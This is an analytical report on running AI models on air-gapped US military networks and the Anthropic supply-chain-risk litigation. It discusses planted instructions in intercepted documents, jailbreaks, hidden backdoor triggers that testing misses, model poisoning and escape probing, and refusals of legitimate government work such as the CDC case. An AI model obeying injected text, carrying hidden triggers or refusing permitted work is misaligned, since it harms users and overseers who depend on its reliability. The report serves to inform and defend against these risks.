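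The government then dropped the "during" part of this claim. At a hearing in March 2026, its lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic had no way to alter Claude once it was on government systems, according to S&P Global. The government also conceded that it had no evidence Anthropic could update the model without the Pentagon's consent, and said an audit was under way. Lin noted that, by August, the government had not claimed the audit had found any malicious changes.

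The two sides nearly agreed on how models are updated. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a live account of the July hearing, paraphrases a government lawyer as saying that updating a model differs from patching software because someone has to install the new version on the system. Unlike Anthropic, the lawyer concluded that each new model gives the supplier a chance to add a restriction without telling the Pentagon.

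The evidence that Anthropic cannot reach an installed copy is therefore fairly strong. The Pentagon controlled the systems, had a motive to find a hidden connection and reported none. The evidence about the quality of the testing is weaker, because Anthropic does not run the tests and knows about them partly as an outsider. The government used Ramasamy's description of the tests in its argument, but has not published its test questions or results.

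The order also covers only Claude on the Pentagon's systems. Microsoft ran its Top Secret cloud and held a licence to the model inside it, and Los Alamos ran OpenAI's model on its own computer, so neither arrangement divided the work as Lin describes.

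## 2024 to 2026: how reliable a model stays on a sealed network

A copy of a model on a classified network keeps the same weights for as long as it is used, which makes it easier to test than a public chatbot. Its answers can still become less useful, because the world changes, newer models surpass it, and nobody can fix its faults quickly. A shortage of processors can also keep an agency from running the model it wants.

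### Knowledge that stops at a date

A language model gets its general knowledge from text that ends at some date, called its training cutoff. Public chatbots can search the web for newer information, but a copy on SIPRNet cannot, so it may name a commander who has since retired or know nothing about a missile that entered service last month. It usually states outdated facts as fluently as current ones, without warning the reader. A model whose training text ended before September 2025 would not know that the Pentagon had begun calling itself the Department of War.

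The age of a copy's knowledge is the sum of three intervals:

age = (release − cutoff) + (installation − release) + (today − installation).

Suppose a model's training text ends six months before its release, installation takes another three months, and the agency then keeps the model for nine months. On the model's last day in use, its newest training text is 18 months old. Faster approval would shorten only the three months of installation.

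Retrieval can supply facts newer than a model's training data if somebody has brought the documents onto the network. ChatGPT Mil, the version of ChatGPT on the Pentagon's unclassified GenAI.mil portal, has an "Offline Search" function that gives detailed citations and that staff can refresh as new information appears, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). It presumably searches a stored collection instead of the live web. The same approach would suit a Secret network, since copying public text onto it carries no secrets out. But each refresh would have to cross the boundary, so the collection would be only as current as the last delivery.

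Even a good collection leaves some gaps. For example, if a report uses a brigade's new name and no retrieved passage explains the change, the model may count the old and new names as two brigades. Shanahan estimated that Maven's users lost faith after six months without an update, but this is a poor guide to how fast a language model's knowledge becomes a problem, because his estimate concerned image models, whose problems came mainly from unfamiliar landscapes.

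### Falling behind newer models

A copy can answer exactly as well as it did on the day of its approval and still fall behind. One way to measure this is task length, meaning how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes about half the time. Suppose that among the best new models this length doubles every *D* months. A model that was one of the best when it came out *L* months ago can then handle tasks that are

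2^(−*L*/*D*)

times as long as those a new model can handle. If *D* is four and *L* is eight, the answer is a quarter. A new model might complete half of the tasks that take a person eight hours, while the older copy reaches the same success rate only on tasks that take two.

The table applies this to some real delays between a model's public release and its arrival on a classified network. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2025) reports that Bedrock opened in Amazon's Top Secret cloud on January 13, 2025, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had released one model under that name in June 2024 and an improved one in October. The announcement does not specify which one Amazon installed, so the delay was either nearly seven months or a little under three. AWS has also claimed, while promoting a service meant to speed up delivery, that innovation often takes 18 to 24 months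 to reach the military.

| Time since public release | Case | Task length compared with a new model's, if it doubles every 4 months | The same, if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | The Pentagon's target | 84% | 91% |
| 3 months | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, if the October version | 59% | 74% |
| 7 months | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, if the June version | 30% | 50% |
| 14 months | GPT-4 in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud | 9% | 25% |
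| 24 months | Upper end of Amazon's range | 2% | 9% |

These percentages are only illustrative. They assume steady progress, but real progress comes in jumps. OpenAI released GPT-4o a week after Microsoft announced its Top Secret copy of GPT-4, so the agencies had probably missed much less than the table suggests. The percentages also apply only to the day a copy arrives, and the copy falls further behind every month after that.

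A model that can summarise a two-page report now will still be able to next year, so the lag matters little to an office that needs nothing more. It matters more to an agency that wants agents to carry out long jobs unsupervised, because an older model is more likely to go wrong partway through.

### The 30-day target

In a strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that new models be in use within 30 days of their public release because the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old" (Department of War, 2026). He told the Pentagon's AI office to arrange deliveries with suppliers to meet this target, and made it a "primary procurement criterion" for future models. He also wanted the GenAI.mil project to give Pentagon staff at every classification level access to leading models.

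If the Pentagon met the target for every release, its users would never be more than a month behind their suppliers' newest models. Three suppliers that each release a model every three months would give the Pentagon 12 new models a year to test. Putting each one on both SIPRNet and JWICS would take 24 installations, each with its own transfer and approval.

Hegseth expected to speed this up partly by removing requirements. He created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any rule not set by statute. He wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a model does not behave as its makers or users intend. Whether that is true depends on the rule being waived, since dropping a test of how often a model invents sources could put a worse model into service sooner, while dropping a duplicate form would do no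 harm.

Progress on classified networks is hard to date. In February 2026, a month after the memorandum, Claude was the only chatbot from the leading companies on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, which drew on a Reuters report. In May the Pentagon approved AI from eight companies for IL6 and IL7 networks, according to Breaking Defense. That month Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the remaining obstacles included security approvals and computing capacity, DefenseScoop reported. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) describes a pilot in which AI agents draft some of the compliance documents that people had been typing by hand.

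*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael as saying that military users of Maven Smart System had seen newer versions of ChatGPT, and also xAI's Grok, by September. Newer models had evidently reached classified systems, but Michael did not give version numbers or arrival dates, so his remarks do not show whether any of them arrived within 30 days.

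ChatGPT's launch on the unclassified portal took much longer and is better documented. OpenAI announced on February 9, 2026, that ChatGPT was coming to the portal (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). In June, an OpenAI official predicted a launch in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*, 2026). It launched on August 31, 203 days after the announcement.

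In Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a former defence official called preparing a model for the portal "arduous". Staff have to find computing capacity, keep track of users and their security conditions, gather the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask. DISA builds the environment, and the NSA looks for ways attackers could break in or the model could escape. Much of this work is needed only for the first installation, so the next version should take less time.

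ChatGPT Mil launched with GPT-5.4, which had reached a government cloud in June. By then OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5.6, and a person at the company told DefenseScoop that its Terra version would arrive on the portal "soon". Customers of Amazon's government cloud could already use Terra in August, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Terra therefore reached a government cloud before it reached the Pentagon's own portal, even though no air gap was involved.

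### Repairs and recalls

Some faults need to be fixed before the next model arrives. One example is vulnerability to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. Jailbreaks are a danger even on a classified network, where every user has a clearance, because intelligence agencies also feed the model captured documents and intercepted emails. An adversary could plant instructions in them, for example to leave a certain company out of every summary.

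Suppose the supplier discovers in May that its model often obeys commands inside documents. It can adjust the model and filters on its public service within days. For the classified copy, the quickest repair is one that cleared operators can make themselves, such as rewriting the platform's standing instructions to warn the model about these commands. That helps only to the extent that the model follows the warning. An updated filter is a better defence, but someone has to carry it across the gap and test it. If the weights need correcting, the new model must go through transfer, evaluation and approval like any other.

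Operators can also go back to an earlier version if they have kept one that officials already approved. That version may have the same fault, since a supplier's successive models often have similar weaknesses. A model from another supplier is a better substitute if one is already running on the network.

The operators control the machines, so they can switch off a dangerous model at once without the supplier's help. A recall can still be difficult because people's work may depend on the model.

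The Pentagon's removal of Claude gives some idea of how long it takes to replace a model. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, after the company refused to drop its two remaining usage limits. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove them within 180 days, according to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. That period ended at the start of September, and on September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month.

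A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the models was simple, but reworking everything people had built around Claude was hard. An office may have worded its standing instructions to suit one model, or written software that relies on the usual format of that model's answers. A replacement that is better on average can still break such software.

The Pentagon believed Claude was a risk but gave itself six months to replace it, and staff kept using it in the meantime. Michael said that the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", so the pace varied considerably between systems. If Claude had suddenly started giving dangerous answers, the Pentagon could have switched it off within hours, but the offices that moved last would then have had to work without it for up to six months or accept a replacement they had barely tested.

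### Processors

To run at a useful speed, a model's weights must fit in fast memory. A one-terabyte model needs at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or six with 190 gigabytes each, connected closely enough to work as one. In practice, it needs more processors than this, because each user's conversation also takes up memory. A classified data centre with older processors may therefore be unable to run a new model at a useful speed, even after officials have approved it.

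By May 2026, a shortage of suitable chips had become a serious problem for US intelligence agencies, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which require a great deal of electricity and special liquid cooling. The CIA, the NSA and other agencies had too few of these chips on their classified clouds, which made it harder to test or use those versions.

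The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion, partly for buildings that could support the chips, but Congress still had to approve it. The White House also moved $800 million from other purposes to buy capacity sooner. Even immediate funding would have left a long wait, because cloud companies can't quickly convert commercial data centres to classified use and agencies hadn't set aside enough money for suitable buildings in earlier years.

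The Times attributed these details to unnamed current and former officials. The White House refused to discuss the shortage and complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims". But Stanley had publicly called computing capacity an obstacle the same month, which supports the general account.

Besides the problem with chips, the NSA had difficulty using ChatGPT because OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the agency. In the short term, the NSA relied on Anthropic's new model, Mythos, which ran more efficiently on the new chips but could also run on the previous generation. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised the NSA to keep using Mythos even though the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The agencies could also have done some work on unclassified networks, but former intelligence officials warned that this might expose secrets.

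A shortage of processors makes the other problems worse. Evaluators have to run a new model while the old one is still serving users, so they need spare processors until testing ends. Without them, either testing is delayed or users have to wait. Operators may also be tempted to round a large model's weights so that it fits on fewer machines. That can change some answers, so tests of the original model no longer fully apply to the one in use.

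Public chatbots run short of capacity too, and Anthropic sometimes had to ration Claude at busy hours. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT is poorly suited to combat because it needs connectivity and a lot of computing power.

### What a fixed copy makes easier

A supplier can change a public chatbot overnight by replacing the weights, adjusting a filter or rewriting its hidden instructions. A customer who tested it in March may be using a different product in April without knowing it. On a classified network, the weights stay the same until the agency accepts new ones, so test results from March still apply to the model in October.

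This also makes faults easier to investigate. Suppose an officer reads in a model's answer that a pier can take a large tanker, and it can't. If the platform recorded the prompt, the standing instructions and the passages that the software retrieved, engineers can run the same question again on the same weights. They can remove a passage or spell out the pier's local name until they find the cause. Because the model's word choice is partly random, they may need to run each version many times, or have the platform record the random choices as well. On a public service, the model that produced the error might no longer exist when engineers investigate.

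Reviewers also learn more about a model's reliability the longer it stays unchanged. To be 95 per cent confident that a model makes a serious error less than once in 1,000 answers, they need to check about 3,000 representative answers without finding one, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At 200 answers a week, that takes 15 weeks. Replacing the model every three months reduces the lag and the age of its knowledge, but the reviewers have to start again before they have finished. An agency that keeps the model for a year can use their findings for about 37 weeks.

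Only the weights stay fixed. New reports arrive in the retrieval system every day, and users ask about places and weapons that the tests never covered. A model that made no serious errors on last spring's reports may make several when a new crisis starts. A fixed copy also helps attackers. A trick that works against it in March still works in October, and a foreign intelligence service can practice attacks on the commercial version if the two are similar enough.

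### Why realistic tests are hard to run

The best test of a model for Secret work would use real Secret work. The prompts would be Secret, so evaluators could run them only on the classified side, using scarce processors. Anyone who saw the results in detail would need a clearance, which the supplier's most experienced testers often lack. The NSA has plenty of cleared specialists, and *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency has a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing models. But the agency's work on GenAI.mil was to look for ways into the system, which is a different job from counting how many essential facts a model leaves out of its summaries.

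Using unclassified documents does not always avoid the problem, because the correct answers may still be secret. Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom gave a hypothetical example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. An AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment data and deployment plans, and someone asks it which units are likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days. No single document contains the answer, but the answer shows where the force is weak. An official might have to classify the answer key for a test that included this question.

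Evaluators can instead test models on invented secrets. Military exercises already use fictional countries with fictional armies, and a test could ask a model to find a planted contradiction among 300 invented intelligence reports. People without clearances could write, run and publish such a test. However, invented reports tend to be tidier than real ones, with fewer bad scans, missing pages and private abbreviations, and substitute data can mislead, as Maven's archived drone video did. Even so, before the Pentagon lets companies train models on classified material, it plans to see how well the models do with unclassified substitutes such as commercial satellite images, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*.

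Public benchmarks, the standard tests that suppliers use to advertise their models, are a weak guide to how well a model will do on real intelligence work because their questions are usually clear and their mix of cases is artificial. Officials particularly value language models for finding intercepted messages that analysts have overlooked. If a model recognises 95 per cent of the important messages and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the unimportant ones, it scores 95 per cent on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. From 100,000 real intercepts of which 100 matter, it would find 95 of those but also flag 4,995 that don't matter, so fewer than two in every hundred flagged messages would be worth reading. The model might still save analysts a great deal of time, since they would read about 5,000 messages instead of 100,000, but they couldn't work that out from the benchmark score alone.

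Questions from public benchmarks often end up in suppliers' training data, so a model may have already seen the answers. A secret test that has never left SIPRNet cannot leak into that data this way.

### Numbers from the field

Most published figures on the military's use of AI tools come from talks and interviews, and none measures how often a model on a classified network makes mistakes. The Pentagon has not published the results of its own tests of Claude, and the inspector general's audits covered contract management and security paperwork.

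The most precise figures come from Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force. By his account, reported in MeriTalk, an AI agent that his team built with soldiers of the Army's 101st Airborne Division in a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another agent, for a White House task force on the football World Cup, cut the time to produce a report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

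Hetrick did not describe a control group, say how many times anyone had timed the work, or give error rates before and after. He also did not say that either task was classified. The second figure could be much smaller if it included the time spent checking the agent's report. Ten minutes of checking would bring the whole process to 11.5 minutes and reduce the saving from 18.5 minutes to 8.5. His team also built both tools with the people who would use them, which other units may not be able to do.

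The two sides in the lawsuit give conflicting accounts of Claude's quality. Anthropic told the court that, apart from the argument over usage limits, its government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance. Michael, who wrote the memorandum against the company, said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Part of this preference may come from the lag in updates, since he was comparing newer models with one that the Pentagon had been trying to remove for six months.

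In September 2026, an official whom Vincent did not name said that 20 minutes with Claude, which the official pays for at home, produced as much work as four hours on government systems. This is one person's impression, given without a description of the tasks, and it concerned GenAI.mil, an unclassified portal. The official blamed the portal's missing connections. Other software could not call its models, it was not linked to email, and the official could not build agents on it.

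The last complaint is odd, because Stanley had said users had already made more than 100,000 custom agents on GenAI.mil. The official may have meant agents that can act in other programs, such as one that reads an inbox and drafts replies. An agency that wanted such an agent on SIPRNet would have to get each connection approved there, even with a newer model.

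## 2025 to 2026: can a supplier control a model it cannot reach?

A supplier might control a model on a classified network by sending commands to the installed copy, if some connection existed, by training the model beforehand to refuse certain work, or by changing its behaviour in the next version, which the government will eventually want. An air gap blocks the commands but not the trained behaviour, which is part of the weights of the installed copy and of every new version.

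In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued. The government first claimed that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, but later dropped that claim. It lost in one court and won in another. The judges who sided with the government relied on what Anthropic could do through training.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. According to Judge Rita Lin's order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In the January 2026 memorandum that set the 30-day target for new models, Hegseth also required a similar clause in all Pentagon contracts for AI services. The clause would therefore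 apply on classified networks as well as on the unclassified GenAI.mil.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person deciding on each attack. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out autonomous attacks, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. For example, an AI agent asked to map a foreign suspect's contacts might go on to profile hundreds of Americans who had phoned the same hotel.

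On the Pentagon's networks, Anthropic could enforce both bans only through a contract, and Lin did not describe any test of whether Claude Gov would refuse either task.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon's other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media.

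### Two laws

Hegseth relied on two statutes that define supply chain risk differently. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about attacks through a globalised computer industry. It concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Section 4713 of title 41 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions to it, extract data or otherwise manipulate it.

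Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts, and it filed both cases on March 9. The section 3252 case went to Lin in San Francisco, and the section 4713 case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The company had very little of the Pentagon's reasoning at that point. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive the formal section 4713 determination until March 19.

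### The government's case

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. He also warned that Claude could drift, or get worse, as Anthropic introduced new data. Neither warning applies to a fixed copy on an isolated network. Anthropic can introduce new data only by training another model, so the drift he described could only affect a later version.

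The memorandum also contains an argument that applies even if the supplier cannot reach the model. Michael called Claude a "black box" that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". Inspecting the weights cannot rule these out, so the Pentagon has to trust the company that trained the model. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests, and had just told the Pentagon that it objected to some lawful military uses. The Pentagon could test the copy it had, but it would soon want a newer one, which would also come from Anthropic.

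A refusal could lead to deaths even if nobody at the supplier intended the model to refuse. Suppose the crew of an air-defence post uses a language model to sort incoming reports, and 40 drones approach. An officer asks which to shoot down first. A person is making the decision, so this is not autonomous warfare, but a model trained to be cautious about autonomous killing might refuse anyway. The officer may have only seconds to rephrase the question.

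Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the appeals case. He objects to the uncertainty when a supplier the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". On this view, the uncertainty is a problem even if the supplier is honest, because a commander has to know before an operation whether the tool will work.

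The government cited three incidents as evidence.

The first was Claude's refusal of some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. The CDC was using the commercial model, so the incident is weak evidence of how often Claude Gov refuses military work, but it does show that Anthropic can misjudge what a government customer legitimately needs.

The second was a meeting on December 4, 2025, where, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. He described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any say in operations beyond its usage policy. Still, a commander who had to phone a company for permission during an attack would have good reason to object. The call would have changed only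 the legal position, because the installed copy would have given the same answers whether or not Anthropic agreed.

The third was a remark about a military operation. Michael said that an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking to a software company that supports the Pentagon, had questioned Claude's use in it. Lin noted that the record did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the work, its legality or something else. Anthropic took no action to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. The appeals court evidently took a more serious view. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a *potential* operation would violate its terms of use. The two accounts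 may concern different conversations. If they concern the same one, the courts disagreed about whether the executive had asked a question or raised an objection.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's main answer was that it could not reach the installed copy, and the government did not contradict its evidence. Without a kill switch, Anthropic could not stop the Pentagon from indefinitely using a copy the Pentagon had already tested, even if the company objected to the operation. If Anthropic trained a worse model, the Pentagon could decline to install it.

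The company also pointed to the tests that each new model goes through before anyone relies on it. These tests work well for finding a restriction that the supplier has openly built in, because the testers know which subjects to ask about. If a model refused 5 per cent of requests about choosing targets, the chance of seeing no refusals in 100 such requests would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

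Testing is a much worse way to find a hidden restriction. Suppose a hostile supplier trained a model to give wrong answers only when a prompt contained one particular ten-digit number. There are 10 billion such numbers, so a million tests, each with a different one, would have one chance in 10,000 of finding it. Anthropic's evidence about testing is therefore strong against the fear of an unexpected refusal on a known subject but weak against the fear of deliberate sabotage, where Anthropic has to rely on the lack of any sign that it would do such a thing.

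The company's record was its best evidence on that point. The two bans had been in force throughout the Pentagon's use of Claude, and in that time the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and identified no supply chain risk. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree, which a company planning to use its model as leverage would be unlikely to do.

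### The California ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but found that the designation, the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors were unlawful.

Much of Lin's reasoning concerns how the government's explanation changed. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, another declaration from him discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and that the threat was "model poisoning", meaning a supplier tampering with a new version before delivering it. Lin concluded that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" access to installed models. The government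 also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The only remaining difference between Anthropic and other suppliers was the Pentagon's stated distrust of the company.

Lin rejected the argument about poisoned versions. The government ran the tests but gave the court no evidence that they would miss a planted fault. It also controlled when any future model would go into use, so it had time to warn Anthropic and hear its reply before acting. Many other technology companies could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, and if that possibility plus a difficult negotiation were enough to make a company an adversary, she thought, the legal definition would have no limit. Section 3252 was aimed at covert sabotage, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

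The government's failure to produce evidence about its tests settled the point in this lawsuit, but it does not show that the tests would catch a well-hidden trigger. Lin had to decide whether the Pentagon had a reason to expect sabotage from Anthropic in particular, not whether the tests would work. The memorandum contained almost nothing to support that expectation except the company's public criticism and its questions.

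The law also requires the defense secretary to determine that no milder measure is reasonably available, and Lin found no sign that anyone had considered one. The Pentagon could, for example, have kept the tested copy and refused new versions while it negotiated. Its rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating with Anthropic. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond.

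### The appeals court ruling

The three appeals judges had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. On April 8 they refused to suspend the designation under section 4713. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that they weighed the "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. At the hearing in May, two of them focused on the model itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas said, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

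On September 25 Katsas and Rao upheld the designation, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform work the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract, according to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the law depended on the company's actions rather than its motives. According to Mondaq, they held that Claude's training could constrain the Pentagon's operations even if Anthropic could not access the model after installation.

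The table compares this with Lin's decision.

| Question | California court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Which law applied? | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Whose actions can create the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes | No |
| Did access after installation matter? | Yes; Anthropic had none, which removed the government's main argument | No; the risk could come from training |
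| Had the Pentagon ruled out milder measures? | No sign that it had considered any | Yes, sufficiently |
| Did the lack of advance notice matter? | Yes; it violated due process | No; it was a harmless error |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

The first three rows explain how the two designations could be judged on much the same facts and end differently. Katsas and Rao said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions because she had applied a law that requires a bad motive. The different statutes do not fully explain why the courts disagreed about the Pentagon's reasons for acting and whether it had considered milder measures. The two courts read similar evidence on those points in opposite ways, and the appeals judges deferred more to the Pentagon on national security.

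Henderson thought section 4713 also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a reposted news story, quotes her as writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary, reports that she thought Anthropic did meet the definition. This is probably a mistake, since it would give her no reason to dissent on that ground.)

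Her distinction between open and hidden restrictions matters for a sealed network. If a supplier announces that its model will not help with autonomous weapons, the Pentagon can test for that, keep the model away from such work or buy another one, but it can do none of this about a restriction it does not know exists. The majority put both kinds under the same law. Mondaq concludes that ordinary training, safety guardrails and contractual limits can now count as "manipulation" if they risk denying the government a function it needs.

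That reading could apply to any supplier, because companies commonly train their models to refuse some requests. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A refusal differs from a shutdown because the model keeps running, so the user can reword the request or do the work another way. That difference might not help the officer in the air-defence example, but it would matter a good deal for most of the work that Claude did, such as summarising documents and analysing intelligence.

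The majority's evidence of refusals also seems weak. Steptoe says the court relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, presumably the CDC. No published account of either ruling describes Claude Gov refusing a military request on a classified network. But the judges were asking only whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable, and the law did not require him to wait for a failure.

The court delayed the effect of its judgment for seven days so that Anthropic could seek a rehearing. On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court (en banc), and the Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Lin's permanent injunction against the other designation remained in force, according to The National Law Review. Anthropic was therefore designated a supply chain risk under one law but not the other. Steptoe noted on October 19 that the Pentagon had still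 not posted the formal exclusion order needed to apply the surviving designation broadly to contractors.

### Control after installation

An air gap removes almost all of this kind of control, as long as people independent of the supplier run the copy. If the supplier's own cleared engineers ran it, they could change its settings or switch it off from inside the network. A supplier could also deliver software with a licence that expires on a fixed date, which would disable it without any connection. Operators can guard against that by reading the licence terms and setting a test machine's clock forward. The government had copies of Claude and was auditing them, but it reported no such mechanism.

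The supplier can still learn from people how the copy is used. The Anthropic executive who asked about an operation was talking to a contractor, which required no network connection. A supplier that hears of a use it dislikes can complain to that contractor or threaten to end their partnership. An air gap does not prevent this commercial pressure, but the Pentagon can reduce it by holding the weights itself or by writing into its contracts that the supplier may not withdraw a model during an operation.

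### Control through training

A model keeps the effects of its training when it is moved across an air gap. Like Stuxnet, which carried all its instructions with it, a model trained to refuse a subject will do so on SIPRNet without any message from its maker, possibly in the middle of an operation. The government's original claim that Anthropic could interfere "during" operations was wrong about the mechanism, but a refusal could still happen then.

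A supplier that cannot reach its model cannot choose when the model fails. Anthropic could not have made Claude fail during a particular raid, since it did not know what users were typing. It could only have trained in a general rule, such as refusing questions about a certain country. That rule would also have blocked harmless questions about the country, and users would probably have noticed. A narrower trigger would be harder to notice, but the supplier would have to guess months ahead which words would appear in the prompts. The trigger could not rely on the date either, unless the platform supplied it or a document mentioned it.

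Unintended refusals are harder to fix behind an air gap than the CDC's were, because the isolation that stops Anthropic from interfering with the Pentagon's use of the model also stops it from repairing the model.

### Control through the next version

A supplier can still exert this kind of control across an air gap, but each new version must pass a checkpoint where officials can examine, postpone or reject it. Lin gave this a lot of weight. If officials reject a version, the old copy falls further behind newer models every month, so the supplier gains some leverage by waiting.

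The Pentagon acted more as if it feared new versions of Claude than a kill switch. Hegseth gave offices six months to stop using Claude, during active military operations. That would have been reckless if he believed Anthropic could turn it off at any moment, but it was sensible if he feared only what might be in the next model, since offices could keep the tested copy in the meantime.

That fear is harder to reconcile with the conduct of the National Security Agency, a part of the Pentagon that began using Anthropic's Mythos within weeks of the designation. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would work with Anthropic on Mythos if it believed the company might poison its models. A shortage of suitable processors may partly explain the NSA's use of Mythos, which could run on the agency's older chips.

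Using the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened, would have had a similar problem. It might have lifted the two contractual bans on the existing copy, but the Pentagon would have depended on engineers working under compulsion for the next version, and it had no reliable way to find a hidden fault in what they delivered.

His 30-day target adds to the exposure because it brings in new weights more often and leaves a month or less to examine each set. An agency worried mainly about what a supplier might put into the next version would replace its models less often, test each one for longer and accept older ones.

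## 2026: several suppliers and the ways of running their models

When the Pentagon decided in February 2026 to stop using Claude, it had no other leading chatbot on its classified networks. It spent the next seven months replacing one supplier with several. Those suppliers deliver their models in different ways, which largely determine who can read users' prompts, who can switch the models off and what a thief could steal.

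### The May agreements

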